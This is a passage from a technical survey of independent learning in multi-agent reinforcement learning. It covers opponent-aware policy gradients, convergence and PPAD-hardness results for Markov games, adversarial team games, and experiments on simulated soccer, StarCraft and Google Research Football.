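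### Anticipating the partner's learning

Policy gradient can also account for the partner's learning, as LOLA does. In the Stag Hunt, let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 hunt the stag. The derivative of player 1's expected payoff with respect to p is 3q − 2, so ordinary policy gradient raises p only when q is above two thirds.

Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to take one gradient step of size η, which changes q by η(3p − 2). A small increase in p then also raises player 2's next q, which adds 3η(3p + 1) to player 1's gradient. This extra term is always positive, so it pushes player 1 towards the stag. At p = q = 0.6 and η = 0.05, the ordinary gradient is −0.20, and the gradient that accounts for player 2's step is +0.19. If both players start with the same probability and anticipate each other in this way, the starting probability above which they learn to hunt the stag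 falls from 0.67 to 0.55.

Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, studied a version that looks several learning steps ahead. They separated the effect of a player's current policy on its own later learning from its effect on the partner's learning. They then trained 100 pairs with each combination of the two effects and measured the share that learned to cooperate.

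| Method | Stag Hunt | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| Plus own later learning | 27% | 8% |
| Plus partner's learning | 42% | 32% |
| Plus both | 42% | 37% |

All the improvement came from anticipating the partner. In the Stag Hunt, a stronger correction helped more, and at the highest strength tested the players cooperated from 63% of starting points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, most pairs still defected even with the best method.

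The correction is not zero at an equilibrium, so leaving it on can move the players to a nearby point that is not an equilibrium of the original game. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore switch it off after an initial period. They prove that ordinary policy gradient then converges to the chosen equilibrium if the players are already close enough to it and it is stable. Switching the correction off made almost no difference in the Stag Hunt, where 42.5% of pairs cooperated, compared with 41.25% when it was left on.

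The method worked less well with neural networks. In a cooking game where two players had to coordinate, anticipating the partner gave the highest average score, 4.77 against 3.10 for ordinary training, but one run that scored 117 accounted for 4.68 of the 4.77. The median was zero for every method. The version that switched the correction off at a fixed time succeeded in none of its 25 runs.

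## What has been proved about independent learning in Markov games

The theorems below differ in what the learners converge to, how fast they converge and what they can observe. Most concern radically uncoupled learning, in which independent learners also share no random numbers.

### Zero-sum games

Two independent learners can reach an equilibrium in a zero-sum Markov game if each keeps separate estimates for actions and states and updates the state estimates more slowly. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2021) gives such a rule, which doesn't require the learners to know their opponent's actions or that the game is zero-sum. In state s, each agent draws an action by softmax from its action estimates for that state, then updates its action and state estimates.

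1. It moves Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′). It divides the step by the probability with which it chose a, so that all actions learn at the same average rate.
2. It moves V(s) a much smaller step towards the average value of its current policy, Σ_a π(s, a) Q(s, a).

While the state values V barely change, each state is a one-state zero-sum game with nearly fixed payoffs, and softmax learners spiral towards a point near its equilibrium. The slow changes in V then approximate value iteration, which converges in zero-sum games because each sweep cuts the largest error in V to at most γ times its previous size.

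The rule is both rational and convergent in Bowling's sense. WoLF-PHC had not been proved to have both properties in games of this size. The proof requires policies that randomise, separate tables for actions and states, and learning rates whose sum is infinite, and Littman's Q-learners had none of these.

The guarantee concerns the long run, because the proof relies on the ratio of the learning rate for actions to the learning rate for a state's value growing without limit. Suppose these rates are 1/c^0.6 and 1/c^0.9 after c visits to the state. If Littman's million steps were spread evenly over soccer's 760 states, each state would get about 1,300 visits, and the ratio would by then be only about nine.

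Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2020), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two policy-gradient learners can also approach an equilibrium if one takes much smaller steps than the other. The number of episodes needed grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the accuracy wanted. The guarantee covers the slower player's policies, averaged over training.

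Matching pennies shows why the guarantee is one-sided. In the earlier notation, x and y are the matcher's and the mismatcher's probabilities of heads, each minus one half, and ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are their learning speeds. If the speeds are fixed, x²/ℓ₁ + y²/ℓ₂ stays constant. A fast mismatcher soon reaches the limit y = −½ and stays there until x falls to 0. From then on, the players circle on a path where x never exceeds ½√(ℓ₁/ℓ₂).

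| Mismatcher's speed relative to the matcher's | Matcher's probability of heads | Most an opponent can win per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.1 |

The mismatcher keeps swinging between 0 and 1 in every row. If two soccer players trained this way, Littman's challenger should be able to exploit the slow learner only a little, but might still exploit the fast one heavily. Getting two sound policies takes two training runs, with the slow and fast roles swapped in the second.

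*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2023) bounds the error of the players' latest policies, without averaging over rounds. In one-state games the bound shrinks as t^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. In Markov games the bound shrinks slightly slower than t^(−1/9), so halving it takes more than 512 times as many.

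The Markov result assumes that the players reach every state reasonably soon whatever policies they use. Soccer breaks this assumption, since two players who both stand still never leave their squares. For such games, Cai and colleagues have a weaker result, with exponent 1/10, that covers play only at the states the learners actually visit. It gives no guarantee against a challenger who steers play to other states.

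### Common-payoff and Markov potential games

Markov potential games generalise common-payoff games, in which any agent that improves its own return improves everyone's. They have a function Φ of the joint policy, called the potential, such that when one agent alone changes its policy, its value changes by exactly as much as Φ does. In a common-payoff game, Φ is the shared value.

Soccer is not a potential game. In matching pennies, the player who switches gains 2 at each of the four steps around the loop, so the potential Φ would have to rise by 8 and still return to its starting value. A Markov game can also have a potential in each state separately without being a Markov potential game. In Zinkevich and colleagues' keep-or-send game, only one player has a choice in each state, so each state taken alone is a potential game. But every finite Markov potential game has a deterministic equilibrium,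 at the deterministic joint policy with the highest Φ, and keep-or-send has none.

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) proved in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* that independent policy gradient reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium in these games. Each small step raises the potential Φ, which is bounded, so the steps must shrink. Where they have shrunk to nothing, no agent can improve by changing its own policy slightly. With the other agents' policies fixed, each agent faces an ordinary MDP. If every state of that MDP gets visited, a policy that no small change improves is optimal, so every agent is best-responding.

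If the agents know their exact gradients, halving the error takes about four times as many steps. If they estimate the gradients from play, the bound on the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁶ for error ε, so halving the error multiplies it by 64. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reduced the exponent to 5. It also gave a learning rule that converges in both zero-sum and common-payoff Markov games, so the agents do not need to know which kind they are playing.

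None of this rules out the trap in the climbing game, because (b, b) is a Nash equilibrium and the theorem promises nothing better. Suppose both agents are at (b, b) and each moves a share ε of its probability to a. The expected payoff becomes

7 − 74ε + 78ε².

The ε² term contains the benefit of moving together, but for small changes the −74ε term outweighs it. The payoff rises above 7 only when ε is more than about 0.95, so both agents would have to move almost all the way to a before they gained anything, and no rule that follows the gradient will do this.

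Agents that start far from (b, b) also get trapped there. From uniform random policies, small gradient steps move both agents towards c and then to (b, b). Q-learners reach it in much the same way when their exploration decreases.

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues) deals with common-payoff games in which interchangeable agents all use the same policy, as when copies of one neural network control a team. If no small change to the shared policy improves the payoff, that policy is a Nash equilibrium. To see why, suppose one agent could gain g by switching alone to another policy. If all n agents moved a small share ε of their probability to that policy, the payoff would rise by about nεg, and the losses from several agents switching at once would be of order ε². For small enough ε the gain would exceed the losses, so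 a small change would improve the shared policy, which contradicts the assumption.

Such an equilibrium may still be unstable when the agents can use different policies. Suppose two robots each choose one of two tasks, and both earn 1 if they choose different tasks and 0 if they choose the same one. The best shared policy is a fair coin toss, which earns ½ on average. If one robot raises its probability of choosing the first task by δ and the other lowers its probability by δ, the average payoff becomes ½ + 2δ², so even a tiny difference between them grows until they always choose different tasks. Emmons and colleagues identify broad classes of games where randomised equilibria are unstable in this way. At (b, b) in the climbing game, by contrast, every small change lowers the payoff, whether the agents make it alone or together.

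### Coarse correlated equilibria in one-state games

General-sum games need not have a potential or a common minimax value, and finding a Nash equilibrium is hard even with one state. Theorists therefore often aim for a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint policies from which no agent gains by committing in advance to a fixed policy.

In one-state games, independent learners' record of play is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium if they all keep their regret low. An agent's regret is the difference between what it earned and what its best single action would have earned over the same rounds. Suppose that no agent's regret is above εT after T rounds, and that the agents then play the joint action from one of those rounds, picked at random. An agent that instead commits beforehand to a fixed action gains, on average, its regret for that action divided by T. This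 is at most ε, as an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium requires. Many simple learning rules keep an agent's regret low against any opponents, even if the agent doesn't observe what they do.

Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weak concept. In rock-paper-scissors, picking each of the three ties a third of the time qualifies, because a tie gives both players 0 and a player who switched to any fixed action would also average 0. Yet a player told to play rock would know that the opponent was playing rock too, and would want to switch to paper.

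In a common-payoff game, a coarse correlated equilibrium can be worse than the inferior equilibrium. If two agents in the climbing game play (c, c) in 41 of every 42 rounds and (a, a) in the other, they average 5.14, less than the 7 they would get from the inferior equilibrium (b, b). Yet neither agent can raise its average by committing to a fixed action. If agent 1 always played b, it would gain one point in each of the 41 rounds but lose 41 points in the other, so it would still average 5.14.

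### Why low regret is harder with several states

One could treat a Markov game as a one-state game in which each policy is a single action, but soccer has five actions in each of 760 states and therefore 5⁷⁶⁰ deterministic policies, a number with 532 digits.

The alternative, a separate low-regret learner in each state, fails for two reasons. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) concentrates on the first, which is that changing a player's policy changes which states come up. A soccer player who has always attacked along the north side may have small regret in the states it met there. If it attacked along the south side, it would meet other states, and its regret there would count for much more. How much more depends on the opponent's policy, which the player does not know and which keeps changing.

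The second reason is that an agent can learn about its opponents from the history of an episode. Suppose an episode is ten rounds of matching pennies, and the mismatcher plays heads in every round of half the episodes and tails in every round of the rest. A matcher that ignores the history averages 0, but one that uses the result of the first round can win the other nine. An agent can therefore have low regret against policies that depend only on the current state and still gain a lot by switching to one that uses the history.

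### Hardness results

The hardness results rest on PPAD, a class of problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. The standard example is End of a Line. In a large network, each point has at most one predecessor and at most one successor. Given a point with a successor but no predecessor, the task is to find another end of a line, which must exist. With n-bit labels, the network can have 2ⁿ points, and two small circuits compute the neighbours of any point. Following the line from its start works but can take about 2ⁿ steps. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player matrix game is exactly as hard as End of a Line, up to polynomial factors.

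Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2023), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, in which behaviour depends only on the state, is PPAD-hard in discounted general-sum Markov games. This holds even for two players who take turns. When only one player acts in each state, there are no simultaneous actions to correlate, so this weaker kind of equilibrium is no easier to find than a stationary Nash equilibrium.

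This result does not apply to policies that vary with the step number, such as those in the cyclic equilibrium of the keep-or-send game, but Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) found another obstacle in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*. They prove three results about games with a fixed number of steps, where each agent's regret is measured against all policies, including those that use the history.

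- With two players whose policies depend only on the state and step, no polynomial-time algorithm gives every player low regret, unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time solution.
- With three players the same holds for policies of any kind, under the slightly stronger assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve these problems quickly either.
- If the game is unknown and has m players, any algorithm needs a number of episodes exponential in m. This result needs no assumption about PPAD.

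These limits apply even to a central program that is given the rules and sets every player's policy, as long as the players randomise separately within each episode.

The proof starts from a matrix game whose Nash equilibrium is hard to find, and builds a Markov game that in effect repeats it for many steps. If an algorithm produces a list of T joint policies that leaves every player with low regret, a player can treat the list as T hypotheses about the opponent. At each step, the player predicts the opponent's next move by weighting each hypothesis by how well it has predicted so far. A standard result in online learning limits the total extra prediction loss from not knowing the right hypothesis to about log T, which is 14 for a list of a million policies.

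If the game has many more steps than that, the player predicts the opponent almost perfectly most of the time and can best-respond. Because regret is low, best-responding gains the player very little, so at some step the players must already have been close to an equilibrium of the matrix game. An algorithm could find that near-equilibrium by checking each entry in the list, which would solve the hard problem quickly.

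The hardness argument applies only to equilibria that mix a short list of policies. V-learning, an earlier method, computes coarse correlated equilibria in polynomial time. Its agents learn independently, but they need shared random numbers to play the equilibrium, because they must draw the same index into their learning history. Foster and colleagues conclude that the policies V-learning's agents play while still learning cannot have low regret, if PPAD is as hard as most theorists believe.

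### Satisficing paths

Hardness results limit how fast independent learners can reach a Nash equilibrium, but the learners may still reach one given enough time. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2023), in *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, study learning rules under which an agent that is already best-responding, or nearly so, keeps its policy, while any other agent may switch to any policy. A satisficing path is a sequence of joint policies that obeys this restriction.

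Suppose two players in matching pennies both show heads. The matcher is satisfied, so only the mismatcher may move. If the mismatcher switched straight to the equilibrium mixture, the matcher would still be satisfied with heads, and the pair could not reach equilibrium until the mismatcher moved again. If it instead plays heads with probability 0.4, neither player is best-responding, because the matcher now prefers tails and the mismatcher would do better with tails every time. Both may then move, and both can switch to playing heads with probability one half, which is the equilibrium. Whichever player is satisfied has to become dissatisfied before the pair can reach equilibrium.

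Yongacoglu and colleagues proved that a satisficing path exists from any starting point to an approximate equilibrium in every two-player Markov game, and in games with more players if the players are interchangeable. For games with interchangeable players, they also gave an independent learning rule that reaches such an equilibrium with high probability in self-play. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024) extended the existence result to all one-state games with finitely many players and actions.

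Random jumps may take a very long time to find a path, even when one exists. If each matching pennies player chose among the eleven probabilities 0, 0.1, …, 1, a joint jump would hit the equilibrium once in 121 attempts on average. With the same choice in ten independent states, the odds would be one in 121¹⁰, or about 10²¹. The path also stops at the first equilibrium it meets, so two agents at (b, b) in the climbing game would stay there.

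### A slow guarantee for every general-sum game

Yorulmaz and colleagues appear to have given the first radically uncoupled rule that approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium in every discounted general-sum Markov game in less than exponential time. They start with a game that has a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon.

Each player keeps a separate learner for every state and step. After an episode, the learner shifts probability towards actions with lower expected cost. Before the next episode, it shifts again as if the costs will be the same as last time. If the other players change slowly, the costs do stay nearly the same, and the regret depends only on how much they changed.

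The main idea is that players learn slowly at the start of the game and quickly at the end. In a run of T episodes, the step size at step h is proportional to T^(−α_h), where

α_h = (3(H − h) + 1)/(3H + 1).

With H = 10 and a million episodes, the step size at the last step is about 170,000 times that at the first. How often play reaches a given late state depends only on the policies at earlier steps. Because those policies barely change, the unknown weights on the late states stay nearly constant, and the learners at those states can treat them as fixed.

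After T episodes, no player can gain more than a constant times T^(−3/(3H + 1)) by switching to any fixed policy, including one that uses the history. The exponent shrinks quickly toward zero as the horizon H grows.

| Horizon H | Exponent | Factor by which episodes grow to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3/7 | 5 |
| 5 | 3/16 | 40 |
| 10 | 3/31 | 1,290 |
| 20 | 3/61 | 1.3 million |

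The constant is large as well. For two players with five actions each and a horizon of 10, it is about 50,000 with the best base step size. Total cost in such a game lies between 0 and 10, so the bound is uninformative until about 10³⁸ episodes have passed. In Yorulmaz and colleagues' experiments on four small games, the players' possible gains fell steadily within 1,000 episodes. These games were evidently far from the worst case that the theorem covers.

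That version assumes that after each episode every player learns the exact expected cost of each of its actions in each state. A second version uses only what each player saw. All players hold their policies fixed for a block of episodes, estimate the costs from it, and then update together. Each player keeps a minimum probability on every action, and in the game being played this must be enough to reach every state regularly. Halving the error requires blocks about eight times longer, so at H = 10 the total number of episodes grows by a factor of roughly 10,000. The players exchange no messages, but they must follow the same schedule of blocks.

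A discounted game has no last step, so the players learn only the first L steps and act at random afterwards. Rewards after step L are worth at most γ^L/(1 − γ) in total. With Littman's discount factor of 0.9, keeping that below 0.05 takes 51 steps, and at that horizon halving the error takes more than 10¹⁵ times as many episodes. L grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the target error, so for a fixed discount factor the number of episodes grows like (1/ε)^(log 1/ε). This growth is quasi-polynomial, faster than any polynomial in 1/ε but slower than an exponential.

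### The lower bound and the PPAD hypothesis

Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove, under an assumption known as "ETH for PPAD", that there is a polynomially small error that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve in all games. This holds for every fixed discount factor and every polynomial limit on the length of the list of policies.

They adapt Foster and colleagues' construction to a horizon that grows with the logarithm of the matrix game's size, and add discounting. Discounting reduces the weight of late steps, so the argument works only if the error is small. At a discount factor of 0.9 and a horizon of 100, an error of 0.00003 in the discounted game can correspond to an error of 1 in the original one.

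Their conclusion describes this as ruling out all polynomial-time computation of coarse correlated equilibria in discounted games, but the theorem covers only short lists of policies that the players carry out with separate randomness. Polynomial-time methods exist when the players share random numbers.

The assumption's name is easily confused with that of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which was refuted in October 2026. ETH held that, for some constant c > 0, any algorithm needs time 2^(cn) to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of three-part conditions. OpenAI and then Anthropic published algorithms that disprove it. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes time 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)), up to polynomial factors.

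The PPAD version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) has not been refuted. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015), in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, hypothesized by analogy with ETH that End of a Line requires time 2^(Ω̃(n)), where n is the size of the circuits and the tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than n by a factor of some power of log n. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), who rely on the hypothesis in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, point out that the new algorithms reduce the exponent only by factors of that size and so do not contradict it.

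A stricter version of the assumption is now known to be false, because an End of a Line problem can be written as a 3-SAT problem with a number of variables proportional to n, which the new algorithms solve in time 2^(o(n)). Yorulmaz and colleagues print their assumption without the tilde, so read literally it is this stricter version. Their proof still holds because it uses the assumption only through a theorem that needs just the weaker form.

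That theorem comes from Rubinstein (2016), *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*. He turns an End of a Line problem of size n into a matrix game with N = 2^(n^(1/2 + o(1))) actions per player, so that any approximate equilibrium of the game gives a solution to the original problem. If End of a Line takes about 2ⁿ steps, finding an approximate equilibrium takes about N^(log N) steps, which matches the best known algorithm. For a game with 1,000 actions per player, that is around 10³⁰ steps, ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms.

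The conclusion would hold even after a much bigger algorithmic advance than the one in October. If someone solved End of a Line in time 2^(n^0.9), the same reduction would still give a bound of about N^((log N)^0.8), which grows faster than any polynomial. Only an algorithm with an exponent of around √n or less would break the argument. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) similarly recovers many results that rested on ETH itself, with slightly smaller exponents, from an older hypothesis that the new algorithms do not affect.

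The positive evidence for the PPAD hypothesis is weaker than this robustness might suggest. Rubinstein cites proofs that an algorithm needs exponential time if it can only run the two circuits and not look inside them. The same is true of satisfiability, where an algorithm that can only test assignments one at a time needs about 2ⁿ tests, but the October algorithms got below that by using the structure of the formula.

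## Soccer between teams and learners built on neural networks

In soccer, a failure to cooperate can occur only when a side has two or more players. Teammates share a payoff, so they can settle on a poor joint policy, as agents do in the climbing game. Their opponents can also exploit them, so both failures can occur at once.

### Two attackers against a fixed defence

Suppose one attacker has the ball and can pass or dribble, while a team-mate can run forward or stay back. If the defence follows a fixed policy, it is part of the environment, and the attackers are playing a common-payoff game. The payoffs below are invented.

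| | Team-mate runs | Team-mate stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Carrier passes** | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| **Carrier dribbles** | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Both (pass, run) and (dribble, stay) are equilibria, but the second is worse. When the team-mate chooses at random, the carrier averages 0.2 by passing and 0.25 by dribbling, so it tends towards the worse equilibrium. When the carrier chooses at random, the team-mate averages 0.5 by running and −0.05 by staying, so it tends towards the better one. Which equilibrium they reach depends on who learns faster.

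Let p be the probability that the carrier passes and q the probability that the team-mate runs. Passing beats dribbling by 1.3q − 0.7, and running beats staying by 1.3p − 0.1. If each player changes its probability in proportion to these advantages and both start at one half, the pair reaches (pass, run) unless the carrier learns more than 121 times as fast as the team-mate. If the team-mate instead starts by running only a fifth of the time, the pair ends at (dribble, stay) when the carrier learns just 1.6 times as fast. Once the carrier has learned to dribble and passes less than once in 13 attempts, the team-mate does better by staying.

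Exploration helps the learners leave the inferior equilibrium. With Littman's exploration rate of 0.2, a carrier that prefers to dribble still passes a tenth of the time. Running is then worth 0.26 to the team-mate and staying is worth 0.23, so the team-mate starts to run and the carrier learns to pass. The learners stay at the inferior equilibrium only when the exploration rate is below about 0.15.

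### When the defence adapts

Now let a single defender choose between pressing the ball, which gives the payoffs above, and covering the pass.

| Attackers' joint action | Defender presses | Defender covers the pass |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, run | 0.8 | 0 |
| Pass, stay | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Dribble, run | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Dribble, stay | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If the attackers always pass and run, the defender covers the pass. The carrier then does better to dribble and the team-mate to stay, and the defender goes back to pressing. No player can then gain by changing strategy alone, so (dribble, stay) against a pressing defender is an equilibrium of the three-player game. Although (dribble, stay) was inferior against the fixed defence, it guarantees the attackers at least 0.3, and no pair of policies that randomise separately can guarantee more.

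Attackers would do better if they could base their choices on a shared random signal. If they chose (pass, run) together in 3 of every 11 attacks and (dribble, stay) in the rest, they would average 0.44 against either defence. If each attacker instead randomised separately with the same probabilities, they would sometimes pass to a team-mate who had stayed back, and their guaranteed average would fall to 0.18.

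The minimax theorem for two-player games therefore fails for teams. The attackers can guarantee only 0.3 if they commit to their policies first, but a defender who commits first can't hold them below 0.44. Equilibria can also differ in value. In a second equilibrium, the carrier passes about 16% of the time, the team-mate runs 67% of the time and the defender presses 73% of the time, which gives the attackers 0.26. This equilibrium is worse for the attackers but better for the defender, and the attackers can get stuck there. If they start with 50% probabilities and take small gradient steps against a defender who always plays a best response, they end up at 0.26 instead of 0.3.

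### Adversarial team Markov games

An adversarial team Markov game has n team players with identical rewards and one adversary whose reward is the negative of the team's total. The team players act without communicating or sharing random numbers. The game is a two-player zero-sum game like Littman's if the team has one player, and a common-payoff game if the adversary has only one action.

*Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for finding an approximate equilibrium of these games.

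1. Each team player takes one policy-gradient step on its own policy.
2. The adversary switches to a best response to the team's new policies.
3. After many rounds, the algorithm picks one of the team's joint policies at random from the run.
4. A linear program computes a policy for the adversary to go with it.

Step 4 is necessary because a best response is not always part of an equilibrium. If a matching pennies player shows heads half the time, every reply is a best response, but always showing tails would give the first player a reason to change. The linear program finds a reply that leaves the team players with almost nothing to gain by deviating alone.

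The running time is polynomial in the number of states, the sum of the players' action counts, 1/(1 − γ) and 1/ε, where ε is the error. It avoids the product of the action counts, which would grow exponentially with the size of the team. The proof assumes that

- there is only one adversary;
- play can start in any state;
- the team players know their exact gradients, and the adversary can compute an exact best response;
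- one can efficiently simulate the game that the adversary faces.

Players in Littman's soccer game start from fixed squares, so a version with two attackers would need random starting positions for the theorem to apply. Although the running time is polynomial, it can be very long. For two attackers and one defender on Littman's grid, with a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.1, the number of rounds in the theorem is at least about 10⁵⁸.

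*Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024) removed the need to know the game. Its players learn only from states and their own rewards, and still need only a polynomial number of samples. They learn almost independently, but must take turns to update. The method also adds a small term to the adversary's objective so that the adversary has a single best response, which changes gradually as the team's policy changes.

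Neither result establishes which equilibrium the team will reach, so both are compatible with the attackers getting 0.26. The team's best equilibrium, called the team-maxmin equilibrium, is NP-hard to find even for two players against one.

The problem is harder with two players on each side. *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* (2021) showed that several common gradient methods can fail in such games. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete with two players on each side, even when the game has only one state.

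| Players | Difficulty of finding an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| One against one | Polynomial time, exactly |
| Two or more against one | Polynomial in 1/ε, but probably not in the number of correct digits |
| Two or more against two or more | PPAD-complete, even if the error only has to shrink polynomially with the size of the game |

Two-against-two soccer belongs to a class of games that is as hard to solve in the worst case as general-sum games. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether finding a solution within a fixed, coarse error is also hard. Their theorem applies to the class as a whole, so a particular soccer game could still be easy.

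### Passing in simulated soccer

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained neural-network players in two-against-two soccer with simulated physics. Each player was a sphere with arms. It could accelerate, turn and jump, and it chose a new action every 0.05 seconds. A match ended at the first goal or after 45 seconds.

Thirty-two agents learned at the same time. The program drew four at random for each match, so every agent played with and against many others. During play, the agents were independent learners, each learning from its own experience and treating the others as part of the environment. Selection also spread successful policies among them. When an agent's expected win rate against a chosen rival fell below 47%, it could copy the rival's network weights and settings, with small random changes.

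At first the agents chased the ball, partly because they earned a small reward for moving towards it. Later they spread out and made more passes of over 10 metres, until such passes were as common as long interceptions. To test for cooperation directly, Liu and colleagues gave one agent the ball with two opponents in front of it and put a team-mate on one side or the other. They counted passes and interceptions in the first five seconds, over 100 trials per side.

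| Training steps | Passes, by side | Interceptions, by side |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0 and 31 | 100 and 90 |
| 80 billion | 76 and 56 | 24 and 27 |

The early agent tried to dribble regardless of where its team-mate was, while the later one looked to pass. At 20 decisions per second, 80 billion steps is about 127 years of soccer.

This looks like the move from (dribble, stay) to (pass, run), but the experiment does not show that the agents escaped an inferior equilibrium. The selection process also changed the weights on the rewards. The reward for chasing the ball soon lost importance, and agents came to value distant rewards more. These changes in the agents' objectives may have made passing the better individual choice.

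Three of the trained teams also beat one another in a cycle. A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B, B 71.1% against C, and C 65.3% against A. Elo ratings, which give each team a single number, ranked B first and A fifth among ten teams. One would expect such a cycle if each policy had a weakness, but measuring how large a weakness is would require training a challenger against a frozen team.

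### Independent PPO on StarCraft

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a team of learned units fights units controlled by the game's built-in program. Most researchers expected such tasks to need central training, in which a network that sees the whole battlefield helps the units learn. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues instead tried independent PPO (IPPO) in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020). Each unit learns a policy and a value estimate from its own observations, but all units share the same network weights. MAPPO, the centrally trained counterpart, also uses the global state in its value estimate.

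IPPO beat both MAPPO and QMIX on three difficult maps. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that PPO's clipping explains this. At their setting, clipping removes the learner's incentive to raise a good action's probability by more than 20% in one update, for example from 0.5 to above 0.6, so each unit's team-mates change more gradually. Without clipping, performance was poor on all six maps tested, and a lower learning rate did not make up for it.

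*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with a carefully tuned MAPPO. The table gives median win rates as percentages. The MAPPO figures for 2020 came from another group's concurrent study.

| Map | IPPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 80 | 0 | 98.4 | 100 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 60 | 9 | 84.4 | 88.3 |
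| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 84.4 |
| 27 marines against 30 | – | – | 69.5 | 93.8 |

The large gaps of 2020 disappeared, so they were mostly due to how MAPPO had been implemented and tuned. The two methods now perform about equally on most maps, but the central value estimate gives a clear advantage with 27 units.

The same happened in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players see everyone's cards except their own. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.00 and MAPPO 23.89, but with five players, IPPO averaged 20.75 and MAPPO 23.04. The benefit of central training seems to grow with the number of partners whose behaviour a player has to infer.

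How well independent learning works depends on the algorithm. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the decentralised version of its method learned much more slowly on StarCraft and failed to reach good performance. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO outperformed independent Q-learning.

Despite its success, IPPO was also prone to relative overgeneralisation on a Stag Hunt task with a penalty of 2 for unsupported attacks. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conclude that the StarCraft tasks do not pose this problem, perhaps because units can coordinate through a series of easier steps rather than matching their actions in a single move.

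### Google Research Football

*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) introduced a three-dimensional football simulator with short drills and full matches. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared seven algorithms on it. The learners controlled their team's outfield players, and the simulator's built-in program controlled their goalkeeper and the opposing team. The win rates below are percentages and include the Multi-Agent Transformer, which uses one central network even during play.

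| Task | IPPO | MAPPO | Multi-Agent Transformer | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner kick | 50.4 | 50.5 | 71.0 | 20.0 |
| Hard counterattack | 71.6 | 81.3 | 87.0 | 56.3 |
| 5 against 5 | 99.1 | 96.0 | 99.3 | 0 |
| 11 against 11 | 52.7 | 45.4 | 59.7 | 0 |

IPPO and MAPPO perform similarly, as expected, because each player sees nearly the whole pitch and a central value estimate adds little. Yu and colleagues treat the two as the same method in the drills they tested for this reason. The learners in the full matches shared one network. In the drills, separate networks did slightly better on some tasks and worse on the counterattacks, so sharing was more a convenience there than a requirement, and it made training much faster.

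The central transformer's lead on corner kicks is more interesting. More players have to coordinate on a corner kick, where they are all close together, than in the counterattacks, where only four are near the front.

The 99.1% in five-a-side is weaker evidence of teamwork than it seems. All the algorithms learned similar strategies, in which one player dribbled and shot while team-mates distracted the defenders. Song and colleagues call these strategies far from robust, because the learners had overfitted to the built-in opponent. QQ's win over Littman's hand-built player was misleading in the same way.

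They then trained a series of five-a-side policies, each to beat a mixture of the earlier ones. The first beat the built-in program. The second beat the first but lost to the built-in program. New policies beat everything before them only after the eleventh generation. Beating all known opponents is a better test than beating one, but it doesn't limit how well a new opponent could do against the policy.

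### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

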